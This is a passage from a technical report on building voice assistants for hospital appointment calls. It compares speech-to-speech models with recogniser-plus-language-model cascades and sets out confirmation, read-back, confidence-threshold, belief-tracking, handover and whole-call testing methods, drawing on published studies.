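*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found the opposite. It compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 Korean questions about written passages, with one synthetic voice reading the questions. In clean audio, the direct model answered 76.1% of questions exactly right and the cascade 72.3%. At −10 dB, the scores were 55.5% and 45.6%.

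Recognition errors explain only part of that lead. Even when given the true text of the questions, the cascade's language model scored 72.9%, below the direct model's score from audio. The two language models are related but not identical, and the one inside Qwen2.5-Omni seems better at this task. Between clean audio and 0 dB, the direct model lost 3.6 points and the cascade lost 4.5, so the two were almost equally robust. A clear difference appeared only when the noise was louder than the speech.

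Korean is a hard test for a recogniser because many words contain one-syllable parts that sound alike but have different meanings. In one case, the recogniser turned a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar into one about the "first" dynasty. Warning the language model that its input might contain recognition errors didn't help, and lowered one model's score by 3.5 points. Stronger language models didn't recover the lost words either. At −10 dB, the four models that Jung and Choi tested kept only 63% to 71% of the scores they got with the true text, and the largest kept no greater a share than the others.

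The same two researchers and four colleagues then tested spoken commands in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni and a matching Whisper cascade on the same written examples, then added background voices to the test recordings. The table compares the results for their larger models with those from the other two studies. Each cell gives the direct model's score, then the cascade's.

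| Task | Clean audio | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Judging comments (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Billa) | 90.4%, 88.4% | 80.2%, 85.8% |
| Korean questions | 76.1%, 72.3% | 72.5%, 67.8% |
| Simple smart-home commands, fully correct | 99.3%, 98.3% | 65.8%, 60.2% |
| Intent of varied home-assistant requests | 86.0%, 82.0% | 33.3%, 26.1% |
| Details in the same requests (F1) | 65.1%, 59.8% | 22.4%, 20.7% |
| Tool calls for a smart-home product | 90.2%, 89.7% | 55.3%, 44.8% |

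The F1 score combines the share of details a system found with the share of its reported details that were right.

The direct model often correctly interpreted requests that Whisper garbled. When a speaker said "Turn off the screen brightness", Whisper produced "turn off this room privately", and the cascade issued a command to change the privacy mode. The direct model set the brightness to zero. But when someone asked for rap music, the cascade got the request right. A smaller direct model chose the right action, playing music, but gave the wrong value, rock.

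### Why the results differ

All three studies used Whisper large-v3, so differences in the recogniser can't explain why the cascades did better in one and worse in the other two. The type of noise can't fully explain it either, because Billa and the study of spoken commands both used background voices. The speech models are a more likely cause. Billa tested four of them, while both studies that favoured direct audio used only the Qwen2.5-Omni family, which may handle noise better than the models Billa chose.

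The tasks also differed. A system can sort a news story correctly from a few words, even if most of the transcript is wrong. In Billa's tests, replacing Whisper large-v3 with a much smaller version barely changed the cascade's answers. When a transcript names the wrong dynasty in a question, or says "privacy" instead of "brightness" in a command, the language model has much less information about what the user meant.

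*From Sound to Sense* (2026) shows how much depends on the recogniser. Following a plan set out in advance, the study compared the designs on a different task, finding objects in aerial and satellite images from spoken descriptions. A cascade with a weak recogniser found 53.0% of the objects, and the best direct model found 72.0%. With a strong recogniser trained for the task, the cascade found 80.8%, almost as many as when it was given the true text (81.0%). A hospital comparing a new speech model with its old cascade could therefore credit the design with an improvement that a better recogniser would also have brought.

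Speech models have improved since these studies. In *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), Qwen3.8 Omni passed 85.1% of conversation tests when given audio and 85.7% when given correct transcripts, averaged over ten languages. In general conversation, a model like this loses almost nothing by working from sound. However, no recogniser produces the perfect transcripts used in this comparison from calls on a hospital's telephone line.

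### Hearing a tone of voice and acting on it

Access to tone helps only if the model uses it. On Billa's emotion test, the three speech models whose workings are public got 30.2% to 43.6% right, while the stronger cascade got 51.8% from the words alone. Billa examined the internal states of two of the three, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and found they still contained information about pitch and loudness. He therefore attributes the low scores to training, which did little to make the models use this information.

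*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested whether newer models take the right action. Each of its 183 scenarios keeps the caller's words the same but changes the sound in a way that changes the correct tool call. In one, a caller agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none put the required hold on the account.

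Across 28 speech-to-speech systems, the routine request was carried out in 41% of the calls where the sound indicated a need for protection, compared with 58% for a cascade that read only the words. Direct audio therefore prevented some errors, but far from all. Of the 23 systems that could take a text version of the test, only 11 used the sound measurably more than the words-only cascade did.

Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would add 0.04 to the four leading systems' score out of 1, while perfect decisions would add 0.28. The systems acted on emotion more reliably when their instructions said how to respond to it. A hospital that wants its assistant to respond to a breathless caller should therefore put the expected response in the assistant's instructions. The exact rates are uncertain because the voices were mostly synthetic and people had rated only a minority of the clips.

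### When the log doesn't match the action

In a cascade, the transcript shows what the language model received, even if the transcript is wrong. If a booking is wrong, an engineer can compare the recording, the transcript and the tool call to find the stage that failed. A speech-to-speech model may leave only the recording and the tool call. If the patient said "thirtieth" and the tool call contains 13 November, the engineer can't tell whether the model misrecognised the date or recognised it correctly but wrote the wrong one.

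Many speech-to-speech products supply a transcript, but it can come from a different model from the one that replies. OpenAI's developer reference states that a separate recogniser transcribes the caller's audio for its speech-to-speech service, and that the text may arrive before or after the reply. OpenAI advises developers to treat the text as guidance, not as a precise record of what the model heard. In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript read "I had otoo accident", but the assistant correctly replied about an auto accident.

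The mismatch can mislead anyone who reviews calls from the log. Suppose the patient says "thirtieth" each time:

| Log | Tool call | What a reviewer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| thirtieth | 13 Nov | The model recognised the date, then made a reasoning error |
| thirteenth | 30 Nov | The assistant booked the wrong day |
| thirteenth | 13 Nov | The assistant did what the patient asked |

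In the last case, only the recording would reveal the mistake. In the first, even the recording wouldn't show why the model chose the wrong date. In the forum discussion *Realtime api not understand phone number*, a developer reported an error with an older OpenAI model that may be similar to the first case. The assistant kept calling a caller named Saul "Ahmed", even after he corrected it, while a separate transcription service got his details right. This is one person's complaint, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

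OpenAI suggests sending the speech model a second request for a transcript. In OpenAI's examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as separate transcription if the model processes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it processes the whole conversation. The transcript should be closer to the model's interpretation, but it comes from a new run with different instructions, so it isn't a record of the run that issued the command.

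A separate transcript can still help check the tool call. If the transcript contains "thirtieth" and the tool call contains 13 November, software can stop the command and have the assistant ask the patient. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because different systems can make the same mistake. In Billa's tests, both Ultravox and its matching cascade turned "mountie" into "Amante", so both missed the clue that a question was about Canada.

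The tool call can also hide an error. In *Unexpected Auto-Correction of Phone Numbers in gpt-realtime-2 Model*, a developer reports that OpenAI's model changed telephone numbers to fit the expected ten digits. One caller gave nine digits and the tool call contained ten, so the number would have passed a length check. This is again a single report, and a text model in a cascade could make the same change. But the cascade's transcript would probably contain the nine digits, so the software could compare them with the tool call.

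The type of system also affects what a hospital has to retest after an update. With a cascade, the hospital can test a new recogniser on stored recordings before testing whole calls, and it can run stored transcripts through a new language model to see which commands change. An update to a speech-to-speech model may change its speech recognition and its reasoning together, so the hospital would have to replay the audio and check the final actions.

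A readable transcript can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* tells developers to check names, numbers, dates and medicines by hand, even when they have supplied a list of expected words.

### Dates, names and other exact values

The evidence that direct models do better is weaker for exact values than for general meaning. At 5 dB in the study of spoken commands, the smaller direct model identified the intent of 57.4% of requests and the cascade 49.9%, but their scores for details were almost equal, at 38.8% and 39.0%. The larger direct model led the cascade by 8.8 points on intent and 2.7 on details.

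Pahwa and colleagues found a sharper contrast in requests that speakers corrected midway, such as "Set an alarm for 7... wait, make it 8." Qwen3-Omni-30B chose the right tool for 81.5% of them but got the whole command right for only 24.8%. A cascade of Whisper and the text model Gemma 27B chose the right tool for 77.1% and got the whole command right for 44.1%. But another direct model, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, got 42.0% of the commands fully right, compared with 34.5% for a cascade of similar size. The speech was synthetic, and the systems used different language models.

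Some of these failures may occur when the model writes the command rather than when it hears the words. In *Heard Enough to Act* (2026), one speech model's tool calls were fully correct in 17.3% of cases when it wrote them itself, and in 53.6% when it wrote down the relevant words and a separate text model produced the calls. The text model reached 63% when given the words actually spoken, so mishearing still accounted for part of the loss. In this test, the intermediate text made the assistant more accurate and gave software something to inspect.

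Other evidence favours direct models. *CV-18 NER* (2026) trained a model to extract names and similar details directly from Arabic speech. The model's error rate for the values of these details was 38.0%, compared with 50.2% for the best cascade. That cascade used a medium-sized version of Whisper, and a stronger recogniser might have narrowed the gap.

The studies favouring each design mostly leave out the exact values a hospital needs, such as dates, names and medicines. Jung and Choi excluded every question containing a digit, and Billa's tasks required no slots. Ray and Barres tested such values and found their speech-to-speech assistants unreliable on dates and names and far worse on medicines. In its guide to gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI warns that exact values are hard to capture from speech and tells developers to have the caller confirm them before the assistant uses them in a tool call.

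A speech-to-speech model may therefore be better for working out what a caller wants in heavy noise, but there is no good evidence that the dates and names it produces are safe to accept without checking. To choose between the designs, a hospital would have to run both on recordings of its own calls and compare every date, name and medicine in the tool calls with what the callers said.

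## Confirming, checking and handing over during a call

OpenAI advises having callers confirm exact values, but this leaves open how an assistant should ask, and how often. If it checked every detail, calls would be long and some callers would hang up. A hospital can instead use its own records for some checks, and have staff take over calls that the assistant can't resolve.

### Saying it back to the caller

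| Method | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation of one slot | "Did you say the thirtieth?" | A wrong date, if the caller is listening | A wrong action, such as cancelling instead of moving |
| Implicit confirmation | "For the thirtieth, would you like morning or afternoon?" | A wrong date, if the caller objects | Errors that the caller lets pass while answering the question |
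| Read-back of the whole action | "I'll move your appointment from Friday the thirteenth to Monday the thirtieth of November. Is that right?" | A wrong date or a wrong action | Errors in details that the sentence leaves out |

Explicit confirmation suits a slot with a doubtful value, for example one to which the recogniser gave a low confidence score. Implicit confirmation takes almost no extra time, so it suits a value that is probably right and easy to change later. The Italian railway system's "To Arona" was an implicit confirmation, and it worked because the caller spoke up. A less confident caller might have just answered the next question.

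Confirming a single slot, such as the date, can't reveal that the assistant has the wrong action. Suppose the patient asks the assistant not to cancel her appointment, but the recogniser drops the word "don't". If the assistant asks, "Is that the appointment on the thirteenth?", she truthfully says yes, and the assistant cancels it. A read-back of the whole action would have included the word "cancel", giving her a chance to correct the error.

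Assistants usually reserve a full read-back for commands that change something. Bogavelli and colleagues expect an assistant to clear up any ambiguity before it runs a command that writes data or can't be undone. For a simple lookup, they expect it to ask only if the lookup fails.

A long read-back is harder to check. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) analysed 51 hours of American air traffic control, in which pilots repeat instructions to the controller. Pilots made more errors once a message covered two or more topics, such as altitude and speed, and the study recommends a maximum of three. A patient doesn't have to repeat the message, but she still has to remember what she heard to spot an error. The hospital's assistant could therefore confirm her identity early in the call and read back only the change at the end.

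The read-back also has to come before the command runs. Xu and colleagues point out that models that listen and plan at the same time may have a tool call ready before the caller has finished her sentence or corrected herself. Software around the model can hold the command until she agrees. This is safer than instructing the model to wait, because Ray and colleagues found that some assistants skipped confirmations they had been instructed to make.

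American hospitals follow a similar sequence for drug orders given by telephone. As the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory explains, the person taking the order writes it down, reads it back from the written record and waits for confirmation. An assistant should likewise base its read-back on the command waiting to run, not on the conversation.

### A rule for when to ask

Whether a confirmation is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Let p be the probability that the value is wrong, and d the chance that the caller catches a wrong value when she hears it. W is the cost of a wrong action, and Q is the cost of asking, mainly the caller's time and patience. Ignoring the cost of making the correction, the expected costs are:

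Without asking: p × W

With asking: Q + p × (1 − d) × W

The second is smaller than the first when

p × d × W > Q

Suppose 5% of dates are wrong (p), callers catch 80% of wrong dates when asked to confirm them (d), and a wrong booking is 100 times as bad as an extra question (W). Then p × d × W = 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, which is more than 1, so the assistant should ask. Asking would reduce the risk of a wrong booking to p × (1 − d) = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or from 50 wrong bookings to 10 in 1,000 calls.

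With these values, asking is worthwhile whenever p is above Q ÷ (d × W) = 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25%. The assistant would need almost 99% confidence in a date to skip the question. If the action is easy to undo and W is only 5, the left side of the rule falls to 0.2 and the question isn't worth asking.

Repeated questions make Q larger, because every extra question gives the caller another reason to hang up. Suppose one question makes 2% of callers hang up, and losing a caller is as bad as a wrong booking. This adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 to Q, bringing it to 3, and asking is still slightly better than not asking. If 4% hang up, Q is 5 and the question does more harm than good. A hospital can estimate this percentage by comparing how many callers hang up with and without the question.

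### How often people notice a wrong read-back

The assumed value of d matters a great deal, but published measurements of how often callers catch an automated system's mistakes are hard to find. The nearest comparison is air traffic control, where the controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for errors. In a hospital call, the patient is in the controller's position, because she gives the date and has to notice if the system repeats it incorrectly.

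*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a 1994 study for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, covers 48 hours of tape from ten control towers. Pilots repeated all or part of 65% of the 8,444 instructions and made only 19 errors. Controllers caught 12 of the 19 (63%), but with so few errors, the true share caught could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. In earlier work on approach control, cited in the study, controllers corrected only half of the errors.

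For another 27% of the instructions, pilots gave only an acknowledgement, such as "roger". A controller can't tell from "roger" whether the pilot has the right runway. A caller's "yes" to a voice assistant is equally weak evidence that she checked the date against the one she wanted.

Patients might notice errors more reliably than controllers, since they have only one booking to think about rather than several aircraft. But they are untrained and may be distracted, for example by walking to a bus. People tend to hear what they expect, which is why the Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* advises controllers and pilots to allow for their expectations. A patient expecting "thirtieth" may easily hear that when the assistant says "thirteenth". If the assistant also says the weekday, she has a second chance to notice the mistake.

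There is less clinical evidence. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, used the aviation practice as a model for reporting medical results by telephone. *Human factors in resuscitation*, a review of simulator studies, describes a simulated children's emergency in which 9 of 125 medication orders had the wrong dose. The team caught only five of these errors before giving the drug. That study didn't test read-back, but it shows that trained staff can miss errors even when they know they are dangerous.

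Read-back also depends on its last step, in which the original speaker says whether the repeated message is right. AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, guidance from a US health agency, requires this step. Implicit confirmation leaves it out, because the assistant assumes the user agrees unless they object.

### After the caller objects

A voice assistant may notice an error and still fail to correct it. Ray and Barres simulated a caller who spelled accurately when asked and corrected wrong read-backs, yet the assistants ended up with the right value for only 24% to 37% of the errors they had checked. The assistants often kept the wrong value or invented another.

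In an example from *Proactive for Uncertainty*, a user corrected a company's name by spelling out "D-U-N-Z-O", and the system changed it to "Zoe". In *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a system asked about only the doubtful part of a sentence, with questions such as "What did you say before 'so we'?" The speaker doesn't have to repeat everything, but the recogniser still has to transcribe the answer correctly. One speaker's words were "For I yeah the whistle", and the recogniser turned the reply into "For hell yeah, the whistle."

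The rule for when to ask should therefore use the share of errors that are corrected, which is lower than the share callers notice. The table still uses p = 0.05 and W = 100.

| Source of the estimate | Share corrected | Benefit of asking (compare with Q = 1) | Wrong bookings per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 80% | 4.0 | 10 |
| Tower controllers, if every error they noticed was corrected | 63% | 3.2 | 18 |
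| Approach controllers | 50% | 2.5 | 25 |
| Ray and Barres, read-back without spelling | 26% | 1.3 | 37 |

Even the 26% may overstate the effect of read-back, because 10% of the wrong values in Ray and Barres' test ended up right without any check. If read-back accounts for only the other 16 points, its benefit is 0.8 and asking is no longer worthwhile. However, the assistants chose which values to check and may have picked the hardest ones, so the comparison may understate the effect. In either case, the hospital would gain more from an assistant that handles corrections properly than from one that asks more questions.

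Recognisers do badly on very short replies, and if one turns a caller's "no" into "yes", the assistant treats an objection as permission. Asking "Which is right, Friday the thirteenth or Monday the thirtieth?" is better than asking a yes-or-no question, because the answer will probably contain a weekday or a date. People who hear a wrong value also tend to say more than a plain "no", so software can treat any reply that contains a new date as an objection, even if it begins with "yes".

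### Spelling aloud and pressing keys

An assistant usually asks the caller to spell a name when it is rare or when a lookup has failed. Spelling helps when the word was rare in the recogniser's training data, but the recogniser can still confuse letters that sound alike, such as "eff" and "ess". Pilots and controllers solve this by using a word for each letter. Prinzo and colleagues recommend that controllers repeat the name of a location and, if necessary, spell it out, so that "Cobad" becomes "Charlie Oscar Bravo Alfa Delta". Few patients know that alphabet, but the assistant can use familiar words when it reads the name back, as in "F for Freddie".

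In Ray and Barres' test, 24% of wrong values were corrected when spelling was used alone, about the same as with read-back alone, and 35% when both were used. Combining them makes sense because the recogniser can also get the letters wrong. However, spelling takes time and is harder for some callers than others.

For numbers, the assistant can ask the caller to use the telephone keypad. Each key sends its own pair of tones, so accent and most background speech no longer matter. The keypad suits a date of birth or a telephone number, and can also collect a yes or no when speech has failed. It doesn't catch the caller's own keying mistakes, and the assistant has to say which date format to use, since "0304" could be 3 April or 4 March. A caller who is driving, or who has poor sight or a tremor, may not be able to use it.

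### Setting confidence thresholds by cost

Many systems derive the error probability p from a confidence score. Genesys, which sells software for contact centres, describes two thresholds for this score. If the score is below the *rejection threshold*, the system discards its interpretation. If the score is between that and the higher *confirmation threshold*, the system asks the caller whether the interpretation is right. If the score is above both, the system carries on.

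A higher rejection threshold lets through fewer misunderstandings but discards more correct answers. These made-up figures for 1,000 answers show the trade-off:

| Rejection threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total cost if the two errors cost the same | Total cost if a wrong answer costs 4 times as much | Total cost if it costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
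| 0.3 | 60 | 20 | **80** | 260 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 60 | 95 | **200** | 410 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 160 | 175 | 220 | **310** |

The best threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as wrong answers become more harmful, even with the same recogniser. Designers often choose one threshold by intuition and use it for the whole call. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, instead used calls to their room-booking system to estimate how much each kind of error reduced the chance that the caller completed the task. They then used these estimates to set a separate threshold for each point in the conversation. A hospital could do the same, accepting "yes, a morning would be fine" at a lower score than it requires for the date.

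The result depends on which kind of harm is measured. *Modeling the cost of misunderstanding errors in the CMU Communicator dialog system* studied a mixed-initiative system, in which both the caller and the system can steer the conversation. It found that accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones did about equal damage over a wide range, but its models measured damage by how efficiently callers got information across to the system. A wrong hospital booking does more harm than a few wasted turns, and the hospital can't work out the harm of a missed scan from the length of its calls, so it would have to set W itself.

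### Tracking several possible dates

A threshold still leaves the assistant with a single interpretation, which it accepts, confirms or discards. An older approach keeps all the plausible interpretations by treating the dialogue as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation, here what the caller wants, is hidden. The system holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible dialogue state, and updates it after each turn. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) review such systems in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*.

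If the caller doesn't change her mind, the revision is Bayes' rule:

new belief in a state ∝ P(what the recogniser produced, if that state is true) × old belief

In the earlier ranked list of transcripts, the patient's new date was either the thirteenth or the thirtieth. Adding the scores of the transcripts that end in each date gives 0.52 for the thirteenth and 0.43 for the thirtieth, leaving 0.05 for everything else. The assistant asks, "Which date would you like to move to?", and this time the recogniser produces "thirtieth". Suppose it produces "thirtieth" 80% of the time when a caller says "thirtieth", 15% when she says "thirteenth", and 1% when she says another date.

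| New date | Belief before | Chance of "thirtieth" in the transcript | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.0780 | 0.185 |
| 30 November | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.3440 | 0.814 |
| Any other | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.4225, gives the last column. The thirtieth is now well ahead, partly because of evidence from the first turn, which a system that stored only the top transcript would have discarded. The chance of error is still 0.186, so the asking rule gives 0.186 × 0.8 × 100 ≈ 15 and the assistant should confirm.

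The caller's answer to that confirmation is also only evidence. Suppose callers say yes to 95% of correct read-backs and, because they miss some errors, to 20% of wrong ones. A "yes" then raises the belief in the thirtieth from 0.814 to (0.814 × 0.95) ÷ (0.814 × 0.95 + 0.186 × 0.20) ≈ 0.95. A system that treated every "yes" as proof would raise it to 1.

A POMDP also determines the system's next action. Designers assign rewards and penalties, perhaps −1 for each question and −100 for a wrong booking, and the system learns which action gives the highest expected total reward over the rest of the call. The asking rule is a short-sighted version of this method that considers only one question. The full method is hard to run because six slots with 100 possible values each can be filled in a trillion ways. Young and colleagues note that exact calculation is intractable, so practical systems approximate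 it.

Bohus and Rudnicky developed a lighter version. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (2005), they trained a model on past calls to revise the system's confidence in the leading value after the caller responded to a confirmation. The model did much better than the hand-written rules then in common use. *A K Hypotheses + Other Belief Updating Model* (2006) extended the method to several competing values for each slot. Bohus's *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces* describes a user study in which the approach made conversations more successful and shorter across a wide range of recognition error rates.

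### When a language model decides whether to ask

An assistant that uses the stored conversation as its dialogue state has no such table of probabilities. The language model decides whether to ask, and recent research tries to improve this decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model estimate how much an answer would improve its action and compare this with the burden on the user. This is a more general form of the asking rule, since it can compare different questions. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the method matched or beat confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task.

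*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In the worked example above, the recogniser's "thirtieth" reduced the uncertainty about the date from 1.23 bits to 0.70. According to the paper, models without a score like this tend to ask safe, general questions that reveal little. A question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" would probably have left the date as uncertain as before.

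*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model output one or more numbers between 0 and 1 for its uncertainty whenever it proposes an action. Software can then use these numbers to decide when to ask the user for clarification. In a typical cascade, though, the model receives only the top transcript, and a transcript such as "move it to the thirteenth" contains no sign that the recogniser may have misheard. For these methods to work, a developer would have to pass the recogniser's alternatives or confidence scores to the model along with the words.

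Ray and Barres measured how well speech-to-speech models judge the risk of error unaided. The systems from OpenAI (in its high-reasoning setting) and Google checked about two thirds of the values they had got wrong, but also half of those they had got right. xAI's system checked nearly every value. All the systems made more effort to check hard or unfamiliar values, but none did so for the caller's voice it understood worst. A patient whose accent the system handles badly would therefore get no more checks than anyone else.

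In a second set of calls, the instructions prescribed the whole procedure instead of leaving the systems to choose: ask for the value, spell it or read it back, correct it, get confirmation, and only then save it. The share of tasks completed under all three sound conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, although the best system reached only 54%. Each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer. Most calls collected a single value, so applying the same procedure to all six details of a hospital booking could add more than two minutes.

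For a hospital, the sensible compromise is to use a fixed procedure for the few values that can cause harm if they are wrong, and to leave the rest to the model.

### Checks against the hospital's records

Checking the hospital's records can catch some errors without taking any of the caller's time. Before the assistant changes a booking, software can check whether this patient has an appointment on the thirteenth, whether the clinic runs on the new date and whether a time is free. If the recogniser swapped the two dates, the first check would fail, because she has no appointment on the thirtieth.

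The checks miss any error that produces another valid booking. Software can reject a move to Friday the thirteenth of November if the clinic runs only on Mondays, but the date passes that test if the clinic also runs on Fridays. A failed check doesn't show which detail is wrong, so the assistant should ask about the mismatch rather than pick the nearest match without telling the caller.

The assistant can also take some details from the patient's records instead of asking for them. Once she has passed the identity check, it can say, "I can see one appointment, on Friday the thirteenth of November. Is that the one you want to move?" The old date, the clinic and the telephone number come from the database, so she has to supply only her name, date of birth and new date. If the assistant gets each of these right 97% of the time, the chance of getting everything right rises from 83% to 0.97³,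 or 91%. The assistant must not do this before the identity check, or it could tell a stranger about her appointment.

Checking each detail as it arrives works better than checking them all at the end. In Ray and Barres' calls with two or three details, the assistant completed 82% of tasks when each detail was validated and it could retry, compared with 64% when it submitted all the details together. They can't say how much of the gain came from validation and how much from the second attempt. A hospital can check a date of birth against its records this way, but callers still need to confirm the new date because the records contain nothing to compare it with.

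### Leaving time to undo a change

If a mistake is easy to reverse, W is smaller and the assistant can ask fewer questions. The order of commands matters here. An assistant with no command for moving a booking should book the new appointment before it cancels the old one, so that the patient still has her place on the thirteenth if the new booking fails.

The hospital can also delay the risky step, for example by holding a cancelled appointment for a day before offering it to anyone else, so that a patient who discovers the error can have it back. However, this makes another patient wait longer for the slot, and an appointment cancelled on the morning itself may go unused. The delay also doesn't help if nobody discovers the error in time. If the patient first learns of the change when she arrives at the clinic, it is as harmful as a permanent one, even if staff could have reversed it in seconds.

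A text message after the call makes the patient more likely to notice a mistake. She can read the date at her own pace, compare it with her diary and show it to a relative. Software should write the message from the saved booking and include instructions for reversing the change. AHRQ warns that people may not read messages promptly, and that typing errors or automatic corrections can alter their content. A text also goes to the wrong number if the assistant misheard it, and it is useless to a caller who has only a landline. An unanswered text therefore isn't a confirmation, and it shouldn't replace the spoken read-back before an important change.

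### Handing over to a person

Some calls should go to staff at once, such as when the caller asks for a person or mentions a symptom that might be urgent. In others, the assistant has to decide when to stop trying. Suppose another attempt costs Q and succeeds with probability s, while a handover costs H in staff time and waiting. If a failed attempt leads to a handover anyway, trying again is worthwhile when

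s × H > Q

With H = 5 and Q = 1, the assistant should try again only if the chance of success, s, is above 20%. Ray and Barres' repair rates of 24% to 37% suggest that one more attempt could be worthwhile. The caller's chances probably fall after each failure, as they do with repeated identity checks. If s drops to 10% after the second attempt, the assistant should hand over. Before handing over, it could also try another method, such as asking the caller to enter their date of birth on the keypad.

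This calculation assumes that the assistant can tell when it has failed. But its most dangerous failures are the ones it records as successes, so it also needs handover triggers that don't depend on the language model's judgement. Software can count how often the caller has corrected the same slot, how many identity checks have failed, and how many seconds have passed without a reply. If the software can't establish whether a command took effect, for example because the database timed out, the assistant should hand the call over and report that the change may or may not have gone through, rather than guess or send the command again.

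The receptionist who takes over needs to know which details are reliable. A summary that reads "wants to move to 13 November" would pass on the recogniser's error as fact, so the handover would fail as a safeguard. A more useful note might read: "Identity confirmed. Wants to move appointment of 13 November. New date unclear: 13 or 30 November. Nothing changed yet." The receptionist can then ask one question instead of starting again, which matters to a caller who has already repeated herself twice.

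A transfer can fail because nobody answers, so the assistant should keep handling the call until a person picks up. Outside opening hours, it can offer a call back at a stated time, read the caller's telephone number back to check it, and put the request on a list that a named member of staff has to clear. A hospital that cuts reception staff after installing an assistant makes handovers slower, because fewer people are left to answer the telephones.

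## Testing whole calls before release

A hospital's assistant can fail on the telephone even when its recogniser, language model and synthesiser each did well in separate tests. Bogavelli and colleagues tested a cascade of a commercial recogniser (Nova-3), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a commercial synthesiser (Sonic 3). The cascade had the highest accuracy score of the 12 systems in their study, but 35.8% of its conversations ended because it stopped replying. In about two thirds of those, the caller had just said fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct."

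In a hospital, the assistant would go silent just after the patient approved the read-back, leaving her unsure whether her appointment had moved. The cause could be the recogniser, the detector that decides when a turn has ended, or the software that connects them. A test of GPT-5.4 on typed requests would not have revealed the problem.

Separate tests also tend to give each part better input than it will get in use, such as correct transcripts for the language model. Delays matter too, because if the model takes five seconds to reply, the patient may repeat her request and leave the assistant with two requests to handle.

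### What each kind of test can find

| Test | Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts alone | Run the recogniser on recordings, or the language model on typed requests | Misheard names, wrong commands | Faults in timing and in how the parts work together |
| Inserted errors | Change a word or block a command at a chosen point in the call | Whether later checks catch the error | How often the error happens by itself |
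| Simulated callers | Have software play the caller in a whole spoken conversation | Faults that build up during a call | Behaviour that the software doesn't imitate |
| Recorded real calls | Play callers' recorded speech to the assistant | Trouble with real voices, lines and noise | How those callers would have answered this assistant |
| Supervised trials | Let real callers use the assistant while staff check each action | Requests and reactions that nobody planned for | Rare errors, if the trial is small |

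Inserting errors is the most direct way to test the safeguards. Suppose testers take 200 calls that the assistant handles correctly and change "thirtieth" to "thirteenth" in each transcript before the language model receives it. If 50 of the wrong dates reach the booking database, the safeguards miss 25% of them. If the recogniser gets 4% of dates wrong in separate tests, the expected rate of wrong bookings is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 10 in every 1,000 calls.

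That estimate is probably too low. Real recognition errors cluster in calls with bad lines or unfamiliar accents, where the recogniser may also mishear the caller's correction. Testers can allow for this by degrading the audio for the rest of the call. A simulated caller may also object to every wrong read-back. Real callers miss some, so testers should make the simulated caller miss some too.

SpeechEvalX tested single requests with inserted errors, but in a whole call the assistant also has a chance to recover. A speech-to-speech model has no transcript to edit, so testers have to change the audio itself. They can also cause failures after the command, for example by having the database reject a booking, or save it without replying. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated tools can't reproduce such failures.

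Recordings of real calls contain the accents, hesitations and background noise that simulations imitate poorly, but the recorded caller can't respond to a new assistant. If the original receptionist asked for a date of birth and the assistant asks for a name, the recorded caller still gives a date of birth. Recordings therefore work best for testing recognition and single turns.

In a supervised trial, staff approve each command before it takes effect. They need to hear the call, because they can't tell from the command alone that the assistant misheard the date. The hospital should count every error that staff stop as a failure of the assistant, since nobody will be there to stop such errors after release.

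### How EVA-Bench simulates a call

EVA-Bench, from the software company ServiceNow, uses simulated callers in 213 scenarios. Fifty involve airline customers, mostly rebooking flights, and 80 involve employees who need IT support. The other 83 concern healthcare, but the callers are staff with queries about things like professional licences and registration numbers, not patients booking, moving or cancelling appointments. These scenarios test whether an assistant can handle long identifiers, but not how it copes with a caller who is ill, frightened or ringing for a relative.

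Each scenario gives the caller a goal and a personality, gives the assistant a small database, and specifies what the database should contain at the end of the call. The caller follows fixed rules, such as accepting an earlier flight only if it costs less than $200 extra, so that only one outcome is correct. The developers ran three strong language models on text versions of the scenarios and kept only the scenarios that at least one model could complete.

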